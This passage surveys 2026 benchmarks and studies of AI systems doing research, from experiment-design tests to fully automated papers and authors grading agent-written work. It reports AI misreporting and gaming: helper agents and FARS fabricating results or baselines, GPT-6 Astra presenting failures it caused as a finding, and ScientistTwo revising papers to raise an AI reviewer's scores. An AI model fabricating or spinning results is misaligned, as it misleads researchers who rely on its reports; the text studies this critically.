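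A researcher with good taste might put thermometers in ten bedrooms before paying to put them in 400. If the shaded bedrooms were no cooler, she would ask whether the residents had been running air conditioning before giving up on the idea that shade cools bedrooms.

### Judging which project is worth doing

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate benchmark from TasteVal, tests part of the first ability. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers tended to agree. A model is right when it prefers the same proposal as the researchers.

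Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, its true rate could be from about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than guessing. The answer key also consists of opinions about proposals, and experts can think much less of an idea once somebody has carried it out, as the comparison of human and AI ideas in language processing showed.

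### How TasteVal works

TasteVal gives everyone the same problem and measures how well they design experiments and learn from the results. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret to avoid contamination, but they published a similar task that they didn't use.

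In that example, the researcher has about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the trained model's average loss on clean text, with every language counting equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, which means using the Zulu text between four and five times. Depending on the result, the researcher might next filter out spam, change the shares or adjust the training settings.

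The model under test acts only as the researcher. It describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 graphics processor (GPU) and reports the results. One monitoring model checks the descriptions before they reach the coding agent, and another checks the reports. The researcher receives a validation score for each submission, but the final result comes from test data it is never shown. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

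Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with experience directly related to their tasks and paid each one to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts then attempted each task with the same coding agent and limits, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best attempt on each task became the human baseline.

Separating the two roles doesn't seem to distort the results much. Opus 4.8 scored about the same when it filled both roles itself as when it worked through the coding agent.

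### The compute multiplier

The main measure compares how much GPU time the expert and the model need for the same result:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach a score / model's GPU hours to reach it

Two runs rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of whichever run did worse. Suppose the expert finishes with 70 points after the full 40 hours, while the model reaches 70 after 20 hours and finishes with 75. The model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If another model finishes with 60 after 40 hours, and the expert reached 60 after 10 hours, that model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

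Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and combined the results with geometric means, so multipliers of 4 and 1 average to 2. For models far from the experts' level, they also used other models as intermediate comparisons.

Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies enormously from task to task. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's number. Until December 2025, the leading models' multiplier doubled every 14.0 months, and since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0).

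Opus 5.5 was also much cheaper, at an average of $282 per run compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The compute limit applied only to GPU time, so the model's reasoning between experiments was limited only by the 120-hour deadline.

### Why the final results did not speed up

The second measure ignores GPU time and compares only the final results. It scores a weak submission as 0 and the best expert's as 1. Models' scores on this measure have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

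Both trends can be right because the last hours of a run usually add little. Suppose that every doubling of GPU time adds 0.1 to the score, and that the expert reaches 1.0 after 40 hours. A model with compute multiplier m then finishes with

final score = 1 + 0.1 × log₂ m

A multiplier of 2 gives a final score of 1.1, and a multiplier of 8 gives 1.3. Going from 2 to 8 takes two doublings, or six months at the current pace, but raises the final score by less than a fifth.

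Part of the acceleration may also come from models getting closer to the experts' level. If experts improve quickly at first and slowly near the end, a small gain in a model's final score corresponds to many more expert hours near the experts' level than far below it. A modest acceleration in the final results could also have gone unnoticed, since the interval around 14.6 months runs from 8.4 to 29.8.

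The compute multiplier is more relevant to a laboratory that is short of GPU time, and the final scores to a scientist who wants the best possible result in a fixed time.

### How the models' experiments differed from the experts'

The transcripts show that models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human attempts, the expert began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also seldom abandoned an idea partway through, and it packed several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

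Newer models keep improving their results for longer. 21% of GPT-5's runs got better after the first 30 GPU hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Models have also become better at predicting experimental results. On 1,173 past experiments, they have closed about half the gap between guessing the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

None of the models invented a new method. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments, and it found no component missing from the literature. The human submissions contained none either. Combining and adapting known methods was therefore enough to do well on these tasks, so the results give little evidence about whether a model could produce a new idea when a problem required one.

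### METR's tasks without a clear score

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America describes two of them in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

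Designing an evaluation is quite similar to designing an experiment, because the designer has to find tasks that reveal the ability in question and can't easily be passed without it. Grading arguments is less like laboratory work, but it involves judging whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given for it, which interpreting a result also requires. METR (2026) had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in its September tests of Opus 5.5.

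The same article reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful. Most likely, a design can be competent enough to meet METR's bar without being something its researchers would want to use. If so, models have improved considerably at this task but still need to improve further. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

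A model can be good at software tasks and still make poor research decisions. In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) found that the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

### When a project should change direction

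*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests the judgment expected of a principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project. The test is based on 248 of the corrections that senior researchers made while supervising agents for about six months on 26 projects, in fields from robotics to rainfall modelling. The researchers checked the projects several times a day and stepped in when they thought an agent was going wrong.

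The model Grok 4.6 wrote each question by reading the project's full history. It recovered the plan that the agent had proposed, then reconstructed the corrected plan from the senior researcher's intervention and the work that followed. The model being tested receives both plans, along with the code, logs and notes from before the correction, and chooses which plan to pursue. The corrected plan always counts as the right answer, so the answer key depends on the senior researcher's judgment, supported by the later work. That work can show that the correction was useful, but it usually can't show what would have happened under the original plan.

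In one case, a small language model scored zero on three groups of programming problems. The agent planned to try a larger model because, according to a note in the project record, earlier checks had ruled out a fault in the evaluation. The senior researcher kept the small model. A later audit found that the scoring software had never extracted the answers from the model's text, so the same fault would have affected a larger model.

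In another project, an agent was fitting the parameters of a cloth simulation. It had set four of the six parameters to zero in every run, and the best values of the other two were at the edge of the range it had searched. It proposed a finer search over those two. The senior researcher asked it to fit all six, because the agent had chosen the four zeros itself and nobody had ever measured those parameters.

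At medium reasoning effort, four of the five models tested picked the corrected plan less than half the time. The best result for any model at any effort level was 63.5%, compared with 73.4% for researchers new to the projects. Every model did worse at medium effort with the project record than without it, possibly because the record contains the agent's own mistaken assumptions, as in the two cases above. More thinking didn't reliably help, and sometimes it made a model switch from the right plan back to the wrong one.

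These scores don't measure how often agents choose badly in ordinary research. Every question starts from a plan that a person rejected, so the agents' good decisions are missing. Sun and colleagues also kept almost exclusively questions on which the models' answers varied, dropping those the models always got right or always got wrong. They selected the questions without using human answers, so the gap between models and people could be larger or smaller on an unselected set.

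### Whether clear feedback explains the difference

| Test | Part of research taste | Automatic score during the task | What counts as right | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Choosing a problem | No | Researchers' preferences | 60% (Fable 5) | 77% |
| TasteVal | Designing and interpreting | Yes | Measured performance | 2.3 (Opus 5.5) | 1 |
| METR's evaluation design | Designing | No | METR staff's judgment | No useful designs | Not reported |
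| Sci∏vot | Designing and interpreting | No | The supervising researcher's correction | 63.5% (best model) | 73.4% |

The obvious explanation is that models do well when feedback is fast and clear. Such feedback, like that from verifiers in coding and mathematics, could help both when developers train a model and while the model works on a task.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the second effect by hiding the scoring method and the validation data on four of their tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54, which is equivalent to losing roughly three months of progress at the current rate. The older Opus 4.5's multiplier fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage.

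Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and those results often predicted the real score poorly. A good researcher can replace some of the missing feedback with such tests, and Opus 5.0 seems to have been better at this.

Feedback during a task probably matters, but a factor of two seems too small to explain the whole contrast with METR's results. Training could explain more of it, because these tasks resemble ones that developers can train on, even when the score is hidden.

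The cases in Sci∏vot suggest that feedback also has to measure the right thing. The zeros on the programming problems were clear, but they misled the agent because the scoring software was broken. In 122 of the 248 cases, part of the problem was that the agent tested a different claim or optimised a stand-in for the real goal.

The tests differ in other ways too. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's view that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and don't need much novel ideation. TasteVal's tasks have both properties, so its results can't show which matters more. Newsroom America also mentions that OpenAI found its own models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, but that suite's tasks were easier as well as more verifiable.

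Several results would count against the feedback explanation. If experts and models worked without a score and the models kept their lead, feedback during the task would matter less than it now seems to. If models failed at problems that have a fast, reliable score but need a new idea, the need for novelty would explain the failures better. If the training version is right, newer models should fall further behind on tasks without a score, relative to their other abilities. Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0 lost similar proportions, which is slight evidence against this, as is the improvement on METR's evaluation-design task.

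### Signs of bad judgment in a run log

An agent's log often shows a bad decision before the final result does. These invented entries come from an agent that is analysing the epidemiologist's data:

| Entry in the log | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| "Raised the hot-day threshold to 32 °C. Error fell from 4.1 to 4.0, so keeping it." | The agent hasn't measured how much the error varies by chance. |
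| "No calls from the harbour district. Dropping it as an outlier." | A zero often means a fault in the data, such as a district name that didn't match. |
| "Using a one-day delay between heat and calls, as established earlier." | The agent chose one day in its first run and never tested it. |
| "Best fit is at the longest delay allowed. Searching the same range more finely." | The best value may be outside the range. |
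| "No effect in the first run. Shade hypothesis rejected." | The data may include too few hot nights to show an effect. |
| "Next: improve the forecast of total calls." | A better forecast doesn't show what shade does. |

The agent can check the first entry by repeating the same analysis several times with different random splits of the data. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 across these runs. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. Even if the new threshold changes nothing, the error will fall by at least 0.1 in about 24% of such comparisons.

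The absence of abandoned ideas in the log is also a bad sign. Some ideas should fail in a long project, and an agent that only adjusts its first idea has probably stopped learning from its results.

### When a person should step in

The best time to intervene is before the first expensive run. About half of the cases in Sci∏vot involved poor planning, such as starting an expensive run before basic checks or running an experiment too small to answer the question. The epidemiologist can ask what the agent would do next after a positive result and after a negative one. If the answer is the same, she can probably skip the experiment.

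She should also look at any surprisingly bad or good result before the agent acts on it. If the agent finds no calls in a whole district, for example, it should open the raw records before it changes the model. A person also needs to approve any change the agent wants to make to how it measures success, and any conclusion that an idea has worked or failed.

Agents benefit from writing down, before each large experiment, the number they expect and the result that would make them stop. Opus 5.0 often did this when Jaffe and Sherburn made it think for longer between experiments. Its compute multiplier was then 1.38 times as high, but the 95% interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the benefit is uncertain. The runs also cost 53% more.

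For a second opinion, she can describe the agent's plan and one alternative to a model in a fresh session, without the project's notes, since the models in Sci∏vot did better that way at medium effort. She should also ask a colleague if the decision would commit several weeks of work, though colleagues can be wrong too. About a quarter of the time, the researchers in Sci∏vot who were new to the projects chose the plan that the supervising scientist had rejected.

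## Handing over a whole research project

In Sci∏vot, senior researchers checked the agents several times a day. An end-to-end system has no such supervisor, so if it misreads a result on the second day, the whole paper may be based on that mistake.

### How The AI Scientist makes a paper

The best-known system of this kind is Sakana AI's The AI Scientist. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that works without a code template. The user gives it a broad theme in machine learning, and a language model proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The model searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.

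The system runs its experiments as a tree search. Each node is one version of the experiment, with its code, results and plots. A model writes the code and runs it for up to an hour. If the code crashes, or a model that reads images finds a fault in the plots, the system marks the node as buggy. The system then picks several nodes to continue from in parallel. It tries to repair buggy nodes and improve working ones, favouring those working nodes that a language model rates most highly.

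The system runs this search four times. The first search ends when a basic version works, the second tunes the settings, and the third carries out the main experiments. The fourth runs ablations, which remove parts of the method one at a time to see which matter. The best node from each search becomes the starting point for the next. Some nodes only repeat an experiment with a different random seed, so the paper can report how much the results vary.

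Next, a model fills in a conference template section by section and searches the literature over 20 rounds to find citations. An Automated Reviewer then writes five reviews and combines them into a decision. The run takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

The tree helps the system recover from crashes but would help less with an error like the one in the epidemiologist's code, where capital letters stopped the income data from matching. That code ran normally and would have produced a tidy plot, so the system would have treated the node as working.

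The Automated Reviewer is also a weak safeguard. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions on 2025 papers with those of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on papers ICLR accepted and on papers ICLR rejected, was 66%. Human committees also scored 66% when NeurIPS had two of them judge the same papers in 2021. But the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the comparable figure for human committees was 17%, so its approval means much less than theirs.

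### Why length hurts

Suppose a project has eight stages, as in Kong and colleagues' scheme, and a system gets each stage right 90% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chance that the whole project is right is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

To get the whole project right 90% of the time, the system would need about 98.7% at every stage.

Both assumptions affect the result. If a check at each stage caught and fixed half the errors, the success rate per stage would rise to 95% and the rate for the whole project to 66%. If the errors all fell in the same tenth of projects, 90% of projects would succeed. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, although a misspelt axis label does far less damage than a wrong income adjustment.

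Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, measured how often agents complete such projects. They took five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the datasets, scoring scripts and older methods. An agent then had to invent a method that beat the best older one. It could use the web, but the researchers blocked pages about the original papers. Each run was limited to 12 hours and $10 of model credits.

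An agent based on GPT-5 beat the older method in 1 of 15 runs. On average it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, most of which repeated the test on another dataset or in another setting.

The successful run also beat the method from the original paper, an ICML 2025 spotlight on explaining predictions from time series, with an average score about 7% higher. However, the average combines two measures, and the agent's method did much better on one (0.589 against 0.463) but worse on the other (0.525 against 0.602), where it also did worse than the older method it was supposed to improve on.

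In one failed run, the logs show that the agent sent more than 55 messages checking on a training job without noticing that it had stalled. In another, it started three jobs, saw that their logs were empty and cancelled all of them after 52 minutes. The agent's ideas were also less varied than their names suggested. On one task, more than 20 runs all produced versions of the same method.

Garikaparthi and colleagues tested several explanations. Giving the agent another 12 hours and $10 didn't help, because it mostly used them on retries. Even when they gave it the main idea behind the missing method, it didn't beat the older methods. On one task its plan followed the idea and included a generator of artificial training data, but the generator never produced any. At least for GPT-5, carrying out ideas therefore seems to have been harder than coming up with them. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and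 Codex with GPT-5.2 were also unreliable.

*Automating ML for Science* (October 2026) similarly concludes from a range of benchmarks that agents match or beat experts on short, well-defined tasks but fall short on long ones. Opus 5.5's lead over the experts on TasteVal is a recent exception, though the model had a clear score to guide it.

### Papers that passed peer review

Many research questions have no such score, so developers have turned to peer review. In 2025, Yamada and colleagues submitted three of The AI Scientist's manuscripts to an ICLR workshop on negative results in deep learning. The organisers had agreed, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from AI but not which ones. One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6, very probably enough for acceptance. The other two scored too low. The team withdrew the successful paper, as planned.

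The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three manuscripts had a 70% chance, the probability of at least one acceptance was 97% (1 − 0.3³), and two acceptances were the most likely outcome. There was a 22% chance of one or none, so the result is consistent with papers of average or below-average quality for the workshop. The team's researchers thought that one of the three met the workshop's standard and that none met the main conference's.

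People didn't edit the manuscripts, but they picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have written the same papers without this filtering, but it would also have written others, at a higher total cost. A user would still have to find the good paper among the rest.

Other evaluations of the system were less favourable. In *ScientistOne* (2026), an AI reviewer accepted none of 15 papers from the template-free version and scored them about twice as high for clarity as for soundness. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an independent study by Beel and colleagues, in which The AI Scientist presented established techniques as new and left sections incomplete.

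Zochi, from the company Intology, passed a harder test in 2025, when the language-processing conference ACL accepted its paper for the main programme. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were involved in preparing the manuscript, reviewing it internally and replying to the conference's reviewers. Those replies can matter a great deal because they let authors correct a misunderstanding or add a missing experiment.

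The best record of human help comes from Sakana's newest system. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that the artificial-life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted as a talk. Its three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject. The paper extends error diffusion, a way of training neural networks without the standard method, backpropagation.

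People chose this topic, the benchmarks and the rules for a valid solution. One rule stopped the system from secretly using backpropagation, which would have raised its scores but made the research pointless. The Agentic Scientist proposed and ran the experiments, and found a way to make error diffusion work with more than two categories. People then applied the best version to a new kind of task.

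Before submission, they checked the code, figures and references. They removed several citations that didn't support the claims and added the original paper on error diffusion, which the system had left out. The manuscript also claimed that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one, and they changed this to say that the two perform on par. Their insertions before submission came to 17.5% of the manuscript's length, and their insertions after the reviews came to another 32.8%.

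A reader who saw only "AI-generated paper accepted at a conference" could not tell these three cases apart.

### What an acceptance shows

Reviewers often disagree about the same paper. *The AI Scientist* (2024), Sakana's first paper on the system, found a correlation of 0.14 between pairs of human reviewers' scores on 500 ICLR submissions. Averaging several reviewers' scores helps, but NeurIPS's two committees still disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of reviewing.

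Failed submissions are a bigger problem, because developers don't have to report them. If each AI-written paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The announcement would look the same as one from a developer whose only submission succeeded. Lange and colleagues avoid this doubt by stating that they submitted a single paper.

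Reviewers also rarely rerun the code, and often they couldn't reproduce the run exactly if they tried. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of 24 research systems had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that even when reviewers raise concerns about integrity, some still give scores high enough for acceptance.

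Before reading much into an acceptance, a scientist should therefore find out:

- how many papers the developers submitted, and how many the system wrote
- who chose the question and picked the best results
- what people changed in the manuscript and in the replies to reviewers
- what share of submissions the venue accepts
- whether anyone outside the team has rerun the code

### What happens when a system publishes everything

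In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave FARS, a system from the company Analemma, nine suggested topics and let it run for 417 hours. It produced 166 papers at an average cost of about $1,120 each. The company made all of them public, including the weak ones, so the failures are not hidden.

Volunteers then wrote 282 valid reviews of 140 of these papers, with access to the code and logs. They scored the papers from 0 to 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The average paper scored 3.23, and no review gave more than 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but only two of these were among the 95 papers with at least two reviewers.

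The reviewers were told not to mark papers down for being short or for reporting a negative result, so those features alone don't explain the scores. The most common complaint, made in 93% of reviews, was about the experiments, which often covered too few datasets or settings to support the main claim. Because the reviewers had access to the code, they also found problems that an ordinary reviewer would probably have missed. For example, 22 reviews described methods or baselines that the system had made up, and 21 described fabricated results.

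This is the most informative test of an end-to-end system's typical output, but it isn't fully independent, because Analemma recruited the reviewers and two of them co-wrote the FARS paper.

### When AI reviewers do the grading

Human reviews are slow to collect, so many developers use AI reviewers instead. Tang and colleagues ran the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool, on 165 FARS papers. Its average score was 5.00, nearly two points above the human average. *MLReplicate* (2026) likewise found that people judged ten AI-generated papers markedly more harshly than the automated process that had accepted them.

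Google's ScientistTwo writes better papers than people do, according to its developers. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave the system problems from 107 papers accepted by leading conferences. For each one, it looks for limitations in the published method, tests its ideas on part of the data and then on all of it, and writes a paper. An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer criticises the draft, and the system runs more experiments to answer the criticism.

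ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. The median gain was 7.7%, and a few very large gains raised the average to 25.2%. These results are substantial, but people had already chosen worthwhile problems and supplied the measures of success, so much of the work resembles searching for a program that scores higher. The system also uses the full benchmark to choose its best idea, so some of the gain may be luck.

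ScholarPeer's scores are weak evidence of quality, because the system revises its papers to raise those scores. After a second round of revision, ScholarPeer's average score rose from 6.9 to 7.6, while the Stanford reviewer's fell from 5.8 to 5.7. The second round apparently did not make the papers better.

The Stanford reviewer was not used in the revisions, so its scores are more useful. This table combines Nam and colleagues' figures with the figure for FARS.

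| Papers | Number | Stanford Agentic Reviewer's average |
|---|---|---|
| FARS | 165 | 5.0 |
| Accepted at ICLR 2026 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | 38 | 5.5 |
| ScientistTwo | 86 | 5.7 |
| ICML 2026 spotlights | 64 | 6.1 |

ScientistTwo's papers score above the ordinary accepted papers and below the spotlights. But the FARS papers, most of which people would have rejected, score only 0.2 points below the ICLR papers. The reviewer gives most papers similar scores, so a lead of 0.2 points doesn't show that ScientistTwo's papers are better.

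Nine experienced researchers also compared 33 ScientistTwo papers with human ones. They preferred ScientistTwo's experiments, slightly preferred the human methods, and rated the two sets of papers equal overall. This is better evidence than the AI scores, and the result is impressive for a system that costs about $3,800 and takes two to three days per paper. But the comparison leaves out the problems on which ScientistTwo failed, and it doesn't show how the system would do without a published method to improve.

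### The shadow evaluations

In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a new kind of test, the shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, so it can't find the answer online. The paper's authors then grade the result as if they were reviewing it for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues wanted them as graders because they had already spent months on the problem and knew it better than a conference reviewer would.

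They used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about whether the personality traits of a language model can be separated, measured and controlled by changing the model's internal numbers. The second was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from the old, and nobody notices until the true outcomes are known. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly, for example because a column uses different units.

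The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. For each paper it had six days, $3,000 of model credits, GPU credits, and full web access. It could send drafts to a separate reviewing agent and three outside AI reviewers. People intervened only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for more readable writing.

The authors rejected both papers:

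| Criterion | Personality traits | Data alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired a set of rented GPUs that kept crashing because of a missing folder. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but this didn't happen. Kirgis and colleagues were also impressed by the literature reviews, and thought the agents' first hypotheses were much like their own early ideas. They found no significant reward hacking. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

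In ResearchGym, by contrast, GPT-5 often couldn't get its experiments to work. That test differed in many ways, including a budget 1/300 as large, but newer agents seem to fail later in the research process, when they have to interpret their results.

### Five failures in the logs

The agents had poor judgment about what makes a result publishable. In the alarm project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". In the personality project, the agent tested only a handful of traits, which it had picked itself.

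The agents also responded to criticism without much imagination, mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. By the end, one paper had a 40-line passage arguing with imaginary reviewers. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. The same tool scored ScientistTwo.

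Neither agent started over. The one working on the alarm rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the remaining 100-plus hours on a paper arguing that such an alarm couldn't work. It could have given the question to a new helper agent with no record of the failed attempts, and it regularly used helpers for other tasks.

The agents used their time and money badly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, although they had instructions to use the credits and could check the balance at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

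Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had a paid credit for the strongest outside reviewer, and one agent never used it.

A user can prevent some of these failures from outside. Software can count pages, and a second agent can start from the original question after a few days. Kirgis and colleagues tried to enforce exploration by blocking the writing stage for 48 hours, but a helper agent could lift the block if it judged the exploration sufficient. The epidemiologist could avoid that weakness by deciding herself when writing starts. It is much harder to make an agent recognise that its question needs a better experiment.

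### How far to trust the shadow evaluations

One objection is that the scaffold may have caused the failures. A reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, argued that deciding when to stop exploring or how to spend a budget depends on the scaffold as much as on the model. A fault in OpenClaw also forced the researchers to reset the agent's session 14 times in the alarm project and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the paper with fewer resets was no better. The two papers' grades differed, at 2 and 1, but both were clear rejections.

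They also repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget. It spent most of the $3,000 in just over two days, mainly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing with nearly 100 hours remaining. It tested its method on data that had changed in the real world, which the first agent had hardly done, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw was the main cause, although it covers only one of the two questions.

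The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. One of the original authors was also on the core team, and some members of that team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this, and have released the reviews and many of the logs so that others can judge. The AI reviewers made similar criticisms, which is some reassurance, but they might have rejected any paper, since the study didn't give them a good one for comparison.

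Two papers are also a small sample, and the study has no human baseline. The original researchers worked for months, and a skilled researcher from outside the project might also get a 2 after six days. The scores show that the agents' papers were far below the standard of a top conference, but not how the agents compare with a person working under the same limits.

The tested models are also no longer the latest. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. They plan to repeat the test on more papers with Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra have since appeared. If newer models improve as quickly at open-ended research as they have on TasteVal, the summer grades could soon be out of date.

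The next round would be more informative if outside researchers worked on the same questions for the same six days, and the graders received all the papers in one format without knowing who wrote them. It should also include a few questions with no good answer. Both agents had to hand in a paper, so the test couldn't show whether an agent would recognise that it had nothing worth publishing.

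## Testing an assistant on your own research tasks

A shadow evaluation requires an unpublished paper and days of agent time, but most research groups only want to know which everyday tasks they can delegate to AI. Epoch AI set up the Epoch Automation Reports to answer this question about its own work, and a smaller group can copy most of the method.

In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help. Epoch graded the results against the standard it expects of its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, both averaging 65%.

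Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, grading by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A group choosing between them from the index would have missed this 17-point gap. Two Claude models met the contractor standard at analysing a data centre, so grading against more than one standard can be useful.

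### Why 65% is a failed task

On Epoch's scale, 100% means that automating the task would be fine. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every October output if a person had submitted it. They also warn that models may score their points on the easier criteria. For example, the models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

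An invented rubric for the epidemiologist's analysis shows how this can happen:

| Part of the rubric | Criteria | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Loads and cleans the ambulance records | 6 | 6 |
| Draws clear, labelled charts | 4 | 4 |
| Describes the method | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusts for income correctly | 3 | 0 |
| Interprets the result | 3 | 0 |

The agent meets 13 of the 20 criteria, or 65%, but she can't use its estimate of the effect of shade. She also has to find out which seven criteria it missed, because the charts look just as good when criteria are missed.

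Even 82% is far from reliable. If a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria, it would meet all of them only 2% of the time (0.82²⁰). The real figure would be higher because failures tend to cluster, but the average share of criteria met must be close to 100% before the model passes many tasks.

One of the October failures would be easy to miss in a quick read. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget (the limit on how much text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these unanswered runs as a key finding about what the models could do, even though its own setting had caused them.

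A grader who checked only whether the write-up had a clear main finding would have given Astra credit for this one. A reader can find the error by opening a few of the blank outputs and asking why they are blank.

### Choosing tasks nobody has published

If the epidemiologist tests an assistant on a paper she published last year, the paper may be in the model's training data, or the assistant may find it online. This contamination can make a weak assistant look strong. Her group's finished but unpublished work is the best test material, because the group knows what a good result looks like and doesn't have to redo it. Before uploading it, she should check how the provider handles uploaded data.

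Epoch's InnovationEval is an example of a test without contamination. Agents tried to discover a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. A model that had trained on the paper might have scored far higher by recalling it.

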